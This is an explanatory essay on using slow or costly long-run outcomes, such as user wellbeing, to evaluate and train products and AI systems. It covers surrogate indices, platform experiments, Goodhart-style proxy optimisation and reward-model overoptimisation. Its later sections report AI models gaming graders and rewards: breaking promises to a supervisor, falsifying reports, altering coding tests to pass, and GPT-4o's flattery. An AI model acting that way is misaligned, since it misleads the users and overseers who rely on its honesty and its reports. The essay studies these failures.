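Netflix's model used only early values of the outcome itself, so it was a kind of autosurrogate. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that it is often hard to do better. A more elaborate surrogate index may combine dozens of measurements, and managers stop trusting it if nobody can explain why it moved. Participants also doubted that companies could remove the bias from indices fitted to ordinary usage data. Such bias arises when, for example, having a lot of free time leads people to use a service heavily both this week and next year.

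These judgements mostly concern whether an early measure leads to the right decision, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. Participants also said autosurrogates do badly when an outcome is too rare to appear in a short experiment, as with travel bookings, when it has no obvious short-run version, or when a product is so new that it may not follow old patterns. A chatbot company could at least ask users about life satisfaction after a week, but people adapt to some changes and not to others, so their answers might not hold in the long run.

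Experiments at the Chinese social network WeChat suggest that a better model can improve predictions of long-run effects. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the earlier periods of two experiments, each with more than a million users, to predict the later periods, then compared the predictions with the actual results. Their method had 59.8% less bias on average than two simpler methods, one of which assumed that the early effect would stay constant.

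The method allows for the fact that software changes are usually permanent. A job-training programme ends, and the standard surrogate index estimates what it leaves behind:

E[Y(on, then off) − Y(off throughout)]

A company that launches a new algorithm wants to know something else:

E[Y(on throughout) − Y(off throughout)]

The algorithm keeps affecting users after the experiment, so the early measurements can't capture its whole effect and the surrogacy assumption fails. Huang and colleagues instead predict one step at a time, using what they know about the user, the user's latest measurements and which version of the algorithm the user has. Their method still requires surrogacy to hold from each step to the next.

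### When early and late results disagree

The workshop's participants named three situations in which sign reversals are more common: changes to the quality or relevance of content; aggressive selling in games, which raises revenue until players leave; and pricing for things like a night's lodging, where the best price depends on how far ahead people book. The best-documented examples involve quality.

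| Change | Early result | Late result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group | Impressions (items shown) rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the holdout group after three months |
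| Bing used a worse search algorithm for a random group | Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day | Users searched on 0.3% fewer days over the whole experiment |

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes the Bing experiment in detail. The experiment ran for 47 days in early 2011 with 2.2 million users. Half of them got results from an older algorithm that scored about three points lower on a standard measure of relevance. When someone in this group searched for "yahoo email", for instance, the page they wanted no longer came first.

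Users responded to the worse results by searching more. On the first day, they made 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group. They also started slightly more sessions for three days. The number of sessions then began to fall, but the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. By the end, they had searched on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 in the control group, a difference of one day for every 67 people. They used Bing a little less often but did not give up on it any sooner. A company that took a rise in queries as a sign of success could have launched the worse algorithm after a week.

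In all four cases, the early measure counted something that people do both when a product serves them well and when it doesn't. People search again because they are interested or because the first search failed. They open a notification because it matters or because they have to open it to find out whether it does. The late measure partly reflects what many such experiences have taught them about whether the product is worth their time. Learning this takes weeks or months, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

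A simple model shows when this produces a reversal. Suppose a change has an immediate effect A and a slower effect that builds up to L, and the slower effect covers half of its remaining distance every h days. The total effect on day t is then

A + L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Google found that a gradual curve of this kind fits its experiments on the number of advertisements. For changes to social media rankings, workshop participants put the half-life h for effects on daily use at around a month. If A is +0.4, L is −1 and h is 30 days, the change looks beneficial on day 14 (+0.12), has no net effect on about day 22 and is clearly harmful by day 63 (−0.37). If h were six months, the effect would stay positive until about day 133, so a two-month experiment would still show a gain.

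A reversal therefore requires a slow effect that is larger than the immediate one and has the opposite sign. Most product changes probably don't meet both conditions, which would explain why reversals are rare. Clickbait can meet them, since it gains a click now but reduces the user's trust. Advice from a chatbot might too, if it comforts someone tonight but delays a decision they need to make, though nobody knows how quickly such effects on wellbeing fade.

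### What past experiments can't teach

A company with many past experiments can learn which early effects tended to precede late ones, but the relationship may stop holding once the company acts on it. One workshop participant called this "metric gaming". Suppose changes that raised engagement on day 7 in past experiments also tended to raise it on day 60. A team that wants a good result could send users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would rise, but for a different reason than in those experiments, so the company would have no grounds to expect a gain on day 60.

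An index can become misleading even if nobody cheats. Participants warned that one fitted to experiments with notifications could be very misleading for experiments with ranking, and that even an index for notifications goes out of date as the notifications change.

Chance errors can also make early and late results look related when the real effects are not. If one arm of an experiment happens to include more enthusiastic users than the other, its early and late results will both look good. Researchers can show this by shuffling the labels that record who got which version. The shuffled experiments have no real effects, but those with high early results still tend to have high late results. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and use the early result from one half to predict the late result from the other. The two halves share the same real effect, but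 their chance errors are independent.

Past experiments are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies usually stop an experiment early if it is going badly, so they know less about how harmful changes develop. This also weakens the evidence that reversals are rare, because a change that looks bad for two weeks but would turn out well after three months, as YouTube's demotion of trashy videos did, may be stopped before its benefits appear. Participants acknowledged that public, systematic evidence on how effects develop is scarce, and concluded that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Even a few long-term experiments can show whether an index works.

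### Retention is not wellbeing

The long-run outcomes in these studies are business outcomes, mainly retention (whether people keep using the product) and revenue. YouTube counted watch time, and Bing counted days on which people searched. These outcomes partly reflect whether a product serves people's interests, since Bing's users gradually drifted away when its results were worse. But in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, impulsive users can spend a long time on a platform and get nothing from it. Even a perfect prediction of next year's retention would not show whether the people who stayed were better off.

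Researchers have paid people to stop using a product to find out how far retention and wellbeing diverge. The largest such study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to deactivate their account for six weeks, and the rest $25 to do so for one week. At the end, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

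Both products had very high retention by the usual measures. About 90% of participants used them on any given day before the experiment, and the control group returned to about the same rate after its week off. But the people who stayed off Facebook felt slightly better, by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of the three feelings. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Averaged across the questions, these gains are equivalent to about 4 people in 100 changing their answer about happiness from "sometimes" to "often". A typical psychological intervention, such as a mindfulness course, improves wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations.

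An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), found that four weeks off Facebook raised subjective wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards, people who had taken the break kept using Facebook less than those who hadn't, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit.

These results don't prove that using the apps was a mistake. Someone may accept a slightly worse mood to get news of their friends, a benefit that an index of three feelings doesn't measure. People who left the apps also mostly switched to other apps. Leaving Facebook cut people's time on it by 37 minutes a day but their total time on phone apps by only 9 minutes, and leaving Instagram had no significant effect on the total. Fewer than 1% of the users whom Facebook and Instagram invited completed the study, so its participants may have been unusual.

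The experiment also illustrates query cost. Paying these participants to deactivate could alone have cost about $2 million, for one estimate per product. Allcott and colleagues also tried cheaper methods, using ordinary survey data to compare heavier and lighter users or to follow the same people over time, but the estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. A surrogate index that predicts wellbeing from records of use could go wrong in the same way.

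Researchers have since applied the design to AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited 625 people and paid one group $80 to stop using AI for two weeks. The title gives the main finding. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, which is five times the effect of leaving Facebook. The trial could easily have missed smaller effects.

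Deactivation trials compare using a product with not using it, but a designer usually has to choose between two versions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of the Twitter feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets mainly by predicted engagement, meaning actions such as replying or lingering. Users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

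Users wanted to see more tweets like the algorithm's choices than like the most recent ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm had a much larger effect on use. In a long-running Twitter experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, users with a chronological timeline saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

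Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm's tweets made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The increase in anger (0.27 standard deviations) was more than twice the increase in happiness (0.12). The researchers had expected the tweets to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the assumption that people return to what makes them feel good. The tweets also expressed more hostility towards political opponents, and readers thought less of those opponents after reading them. The audit measured immediate reactions, though, and the researchers note that these may not last.

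Ranking by what users said they wanted also had drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each user had rated highest, the result was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards opponents. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might do better. Even so, a user's stated preference about a tweet is another proxy for what will benefit them.

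Even in longer experiments, it is hard to detect any effect of ranking on people's lives. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. But Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people six months after withholding a major ranking change from some of them, and found no difference in general wellbeing between the two groups. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations.

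Ranking could still have effects that these experiments miss. Publishers change what they produce when the algorithm changes, and everyone sees the results, including the control group. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, as when diet videos reach someone with an eating disorder. It may also be possible to improve such outcomes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, and reports less polarization without a loss of engagement. However, only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension kept it for at least a week.

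### Asking users and rating content

Many platforms use quality signals as well as engagement. These signals are scores for an item that don't depend on who is viewing it, and they may come from paid raters or from a model trained on those raters' scores. YouTube, for example, predicts whether a video is sensationalist, and Facebook has used the share of a website's visitors who arrive from elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues summarise an earlier workshop whose participants generally believed that many such signals increase long-run retention. The Facebook and YouTube reversals support this belief.

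The other main approach is to ask. Five of the seven platforms at that workshop already used item-level surveys, which ask users about a particular post or video. The method has three steps:

1. Show a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?"
2. Train a model to predict the answers from the item, the user and the user's behaviour.
3. Add the predicted answer to the ranking score for everyone, with its own weight.

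Predicting users' survey answers is much like fitting a reward model to human ratings, and it lets a platform use a small number of answers to inform billions of decisions. A random sample also represents users more evenly than clicks do, because a large share of clicks come from a small number of very active users. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

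Predictions of users' survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only 4% of the variation. They also work better for some topics and users than for others. Answers depend a good deal on a question's wording. For example, people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most answers are 4 or 5, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

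Letting users adjust the ranking themselves avoids the need for predictions, but on most platforms only a few percent do. Their settings also may not reflect a considered preference. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did. When it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden.

Surveys about a user's whole experience come closer to the true objective, but an internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Narrower questions are more useful for these decisions. For example, platforms have reduced unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but have found it hard to improve teenagers' general wellbeing. In one Instagram study, hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing.

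The way companies choose survey questions also limits what they can learn from the answers. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term retention and that other models did not. If a company keeps only the questions that predict retention, it will discard the ones that could show where retention and users' interests diverge. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by asking users whether a conversation helped them, then keeping the question only if those who say yes come back more often.

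## What happens when the cheap signal is optimised

Platforms mostly use proxies to choose between a few versions of a product that people have designed. Training an AI system searches a much larger set of possible behaviours for the ones that score highest. A proxy that works well for choosing between versions can fail as a training target, because a high score can come from a good outcome or from an error in the proxy, and searching for high scores also selects for errors. Training can also produce behaviour that was rare or absent in the data used to check the proxy, much as a platform team can time its notifications for the day the company measures engagement.

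*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example, in which a system has three possible answers to a question.

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Answer C is the worst answer but has the highest proxy score, because the score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. Since C is rare, scores and quality still correlate at 0.88 in the system's ordinary output, so a designer who checked the proxy against past data would probably be happy with it.

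Now suppose the designer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a simple form of optimisation called best-of-n sampling.

| Answers generated (n) | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little selection helps because it mostly replaces B with A, but further selection replaces A with C. With 19 answers, the gain has disappeared, even though the proxy score has risen at every step.

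### When the errors are well behaved

Many imperfect proxies do less damage than this. Suppose that P = U + e, where the true value U and the error e are independent and both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero. U has a variance of 1 and e has a variance of s². The expected true value of an option with proxy score p is then

E[U | P = p] = p / (1 + s²)

If s² is 1, half of any high score is luck. The best-scoring of 100 options has a proxy score of about 3.5 on average but a true value of only 1.8. A designer who could observe U directly would find an option worth 2.5. Optimising the proxy therefore achieves less than it seems to, but searching more options still helps. The best-scoring of 10,000 options has an average true value of 2.7.

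A designer can use the formula to discount apparent gains. If the errors in people's predictions of their own feelings had this simple form, the correlation of 0.28 would make only 8% of the apparent gain from choosing by those predictions real. Picking the option with the highest prediction out of 100 would still improve the outcome by 0.7 standard deviations.

Letting the error depend on the true value changes less than one might expect. If the two have covariance c and are still jointly Gaussian, the formula becomes

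E[U | P = p] = p × (1 + c) / (1 + 2c + s²)

The multiplier has the same sign as the correlation between P and U. In the Gaussian model, a proxy that correlates positively with the true objective on past data therefore never becomes harmful, however hard a system optimises it. Overoptimisation requires something this model leaves out, such as a rare answer like C. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes several ways the true objective can change as optimisation increases: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. Which one occurs depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

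### When a few errors are enormous

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Share returns are a familiar example of heavy tails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They prove that if the error is independent of U and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

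E[U | P ≥ t] → E[U] as t → ∞

When the errors in the score are heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, U, a designer who accepts only options with extremely high scores ends up with options that are no better than average. This is because when the sum of two independent quantities is extremely large, the heavy-tailed one almost always accounts for it. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, the expected U grows without limit as the required score rises, provided U has no upper limit.

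The usual RLHF penalty for straying from the starting point is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(x) ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

where π₀(x) and π(x) are the probabilities of output x before and after training. It is zero if training changes nothing. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this safeguard. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, so one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. If training makes such outputs one in 100, the average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is only 0.15. If it instead makes errors above a million occur once in 100,000 outputs, the average score rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. Nearly all the system's outputs would be as good or bad as before.

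Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for ordinary machine-written text followed an approximately normal distribution. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but using the best example they found in 1% of outputs would have raised the average score by only 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. They could not search every possible text, but the results are some evidence that the catastrophic case isn't typical of current reward models.

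A score with a maximum, such as 35 on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, can't have a heavy tail, but capping a score can create a different problem. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. A chatbot with a capped wellbeing score might likewise treat a bad month and a ruined life as equally bad.

Light tails aren't enough if the size of the errors depends on the true value. In one of the paper's examples, errors with a standard deviation of 2 affect only outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, and the proxy scores all other outputs correctly. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality. But the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary outputs with large errors, so the average true value of the selected outputs never exceeds 1, however strict the selection.

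### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also be accurate about everything it measures and still omit something important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this case with a model that makes the following assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, each with a lowest possible value, and U increases with every one of them.
- Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another.
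- The proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others.
- The system keeps raising the proxy as far as the resources allow.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could still raise the proxy by moving resources from that attribute to one the proxy measures.

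Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy must end badly. For any such proxy and any level of true value, however low, U will eventually fall to that level or below if an ignored attribute can get bad enough. The theorem also requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that nobody can keep changing the world in any one direction without either running out of resources or making things bad. Diminishing returns are a typical reason this condition holds.

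In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True utility, U, is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designer's proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, because community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The table adds an invented starting point and the assumption that the system moves resources evenly.

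| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first changes are improvements, because revenue and quality were low compared with the other two attributes. The true value peaks when the proxy reaches 10, but the proxy keeps rising, so the designer can't use it to detect the peak.

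### How often to check the true objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a designer can avoid this decline by updating the proxy at regular intervals. The designer calculates each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much U increases per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the level of the attribute and C is the total use of resources. In the example, the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so at the start it is 0.17 for revenue and 0.08 for wellbeing. The designer puts the most sensitive attributes in the proxy. Within some distance r of the current state, raising this proxy then also raises U, as long as the system doesn't waste resources. (If it might waste them, the only choice with a guarantee is to switch it off immediately.) Let v be the greatest speed at which the system changes the world and δ the time between updates. Improvement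 is guaranteed if

v × δ < r

How often a designer must query the true objective depends on how fast the system changes the world. If the system changes the world twice as fast, the designer must query the objective twice as often.

The theorem assumes that the designer can see the current state. A designer who measures wellbeing with six-month follow-ups sees it as it was half a year ago. If the recommendation system raises revenue and quality by one point each per month, the true value peaks after two months and falls to the value in the bottom row of the table after about four, before the first follow-up results arrive. If the system moves at a tenth of that speed, the peak comes after 20 months. A designer who stops as soon as the delayed results show the peak will stop in month 26, when the true value is 19.8, only 0.2 below its peak, but the improvement took ten times as long. A long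 horizon limits how quickly a system can safely change people's lives, even if every query is free.

Noise adds to the difficulty, because further optimisation hardly changes the true value near the peak, which makes the turning point easy to miss.

Developers already update their proxies in a similar way when they retrain reward models on new human ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round.

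### Are the assumptions reasonable?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem applies only if an ignored attribute can get bad enough. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. If both start at 3, optimising the proxy lowers the total from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't fall below zero.

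The theorem's compactness assumption is too strong. It excludes any U with a lower limit, but a proxy can do serious harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, the theorem doesn't apply if a designer uses a wellbeing score such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale as U, because the lowest possible score on that scale is 5.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some attribute the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum, and every possible world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If a proxy ignores friendship, for example, the condition holds for a user whose life would be worse without any friends, whatever else improved. Together with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, the condition implies that optimising the proxy will eventually leave the user worse off than at the start.

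Actual Balance seems plausible for most people's lives. The assumption that the system has enough control to push an ignored attribute to its minimum is probably weaker. For example, a chatbot can influence how often someone sees their friends, but the friends also affect this. The result also gives no estimate of how long the harm would take to appear.

Neth objects to updating the proxy because doing so requires measuring every attribute and the true value, and someone who could do that would not need a proxy. This is a good objection for goals that nobody can measure, but it is less convincing for expensive objectives, which a designer can measure, just not often or quickly enough to train on. The designer could train on a proxy and use a few measurements of the true objective to correct it.

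A less demanding strategy, which Neth considers more plausible, is to stop optimising when things start to get worse. The designer then needs to know only whether U is rising or falling. Neth points out that even this is difficult, because effects may be delayed and a decline may have other causes. A randomly assigned control group would help separate the system's effects from those of other events, but it would not shorten the delay.

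*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about fixed objectives, without assuming that attributes compete for resources. It calculates how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain if an extremely capable system is to pursue it safely. In simplified form,

information needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, calculated for the most attainable outcome and averaged over the environments the system might face. D measures how far the required performance is above what the system would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal. If the required performance is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and pursuing an unrelated goal would achieve 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between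 two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which may be feasible with quick ratings but hardly with six-month follow-ups.

The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is too pessimistic for wellbeing, because advice that isolates one user would probably harm similar users too. The paper also considers groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value. It argues that the requirement could still be very large, but this relies on another strong assumption, that a whole group is as hard to reach as a single outcome.

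The result applies to a system that optimises a fixed objective as far as possible. The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, even a little information about preferences is enough to construct a proxy that is better to optimise to a limited degree than not to optimise. How much continual updating would help remains an open question.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the problem measurable. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model as the true objective and trained other reward models to imitate its choices. When they optimised against these proxies, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

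R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. Whatever their values, the gain disappears completely at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

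A designer with an expensive objective needs to know how much optimisation a given number of queries can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons in the training data, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, the data can support a gain of up to 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ with a million. If p is 0.01, the limits are 2.5σ and 4.5σ. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula (7.6 for 1,000 comparisons when p is 1), the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors.

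Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted relationship using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

This is fairly good news for anyone who can make only a few queries, because the first thousand produce much of the improvement. But the theory assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and that the comparisons measure the true objective. If a chatbot company collected a million comparisons of users' first impressions, the formula would predict how much it could improve those impressions, not users' long-run wellbeing.

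More recent experiments have found overoptimisation on practical tasks. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning whose proxy reward climbed during training while its accuracy on 320 test problems fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 problems and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy fell early in the 476-step run, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 on a separate set of 84 problems. The researchers could detect the decline because the problems had known answers, but a designer training for wellbeing would have seen only the rising reward.

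*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes another case, in which a change to a model's prompt raised its "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt led the model to mimic the expected wording, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied 15 games and simulated tasks and found that how often systems exploited the reward depended strongly on how well the reward matched the true objective.

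### Learning to please the grader

A model can learn a general strategy of working out what the grader, the process that scores its outputs, is likely to reward, instead of discovering the flaws in each proxy separately. A simple version is agreeing with whoever is rating the conversation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the general strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

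To test for reward-seeking, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code, such as single quotation marks, and company leaders who preferred another, such as double quotation marks. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies then wrote in the style that their documents attributed to the grader, this was evidence of reward-seeking. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies weren't simply imitating an example.

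Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leaders. Its behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The experiments also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

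| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the early model, the late-stage model looks much more honest if the grader rewards honesty and much less honest if it doesn't. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by altering them. On short programming tasks, the documents shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points before such training and 15 after.

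The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on two of the four main coding tests. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of related behaviour elsewhere, in a report by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the model's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.

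Reward-seeking would complicate the use of expensive evaluations. If a company trained its chatbot on six-month follow-ups with users, a reward-seeking chatbot might give better advice to those who seemed likely to take part, for instance because they had mentioned agreeing to a survey. The company could reduce this risk by choosing whom to contact at random after the conversations had ended, and by keeping some of the results out of training.

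## What studies of chatbot users show

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several already used in ChatGPT's reinforcement learning. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

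OpenAI gave no weights, but an invented example shows how separate improvements can add up to a failure. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight w and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer leads by

0.2w − 0.4(1 − w) = 0.6w − 0.4

Training therefore favours the frank answer only if w is above two-thirds. Moving 20% of the total weight to user ratings lowers w from 1 to 0.8, which looks harmless because training still favours the frank answer. A second such change lowers w to 0.6, and training then favours the flattering answer.

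OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the update, and their ratings, preferences and usage, compared with those for the old version, suggested they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when user tests look good.

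Nobody measured whether the update left users worse off. People often cite the episode to support three claims that need separate evidence: that users' approval of a chatbot diverges from their later wellbeing, that training on approval causes the divergence, and that the effects are large.

### Approval and later wellbeing

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether people benefit from advice they are willing to follow. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to different versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

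By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% had followed it. But the people who had discussed a problem were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies. Their combined score on ten questionnaires was about 0.09 standard deviations lower right after the conversation and about 0.02 lower at the follow-up. The 95% interval for the follow-up difference is −0.07 to 0.04, so a lasting benefit of more than 0.04 over the hobby conversation is unlikely.

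A company without a control group could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. At the follow-up, wellbeing had improved by 0.11 more among people who had followed the advice than among those who hadn't. But in the control group, who had talked about hobbies, the difference between those who followed the chatbot's suggestions and those who didn't was larger, at 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were already motivated to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

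Giving the chatbot personal information about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised their wellbeing at the follow-up slightly, by 0.05, but only to about the same level as the hobby group's. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

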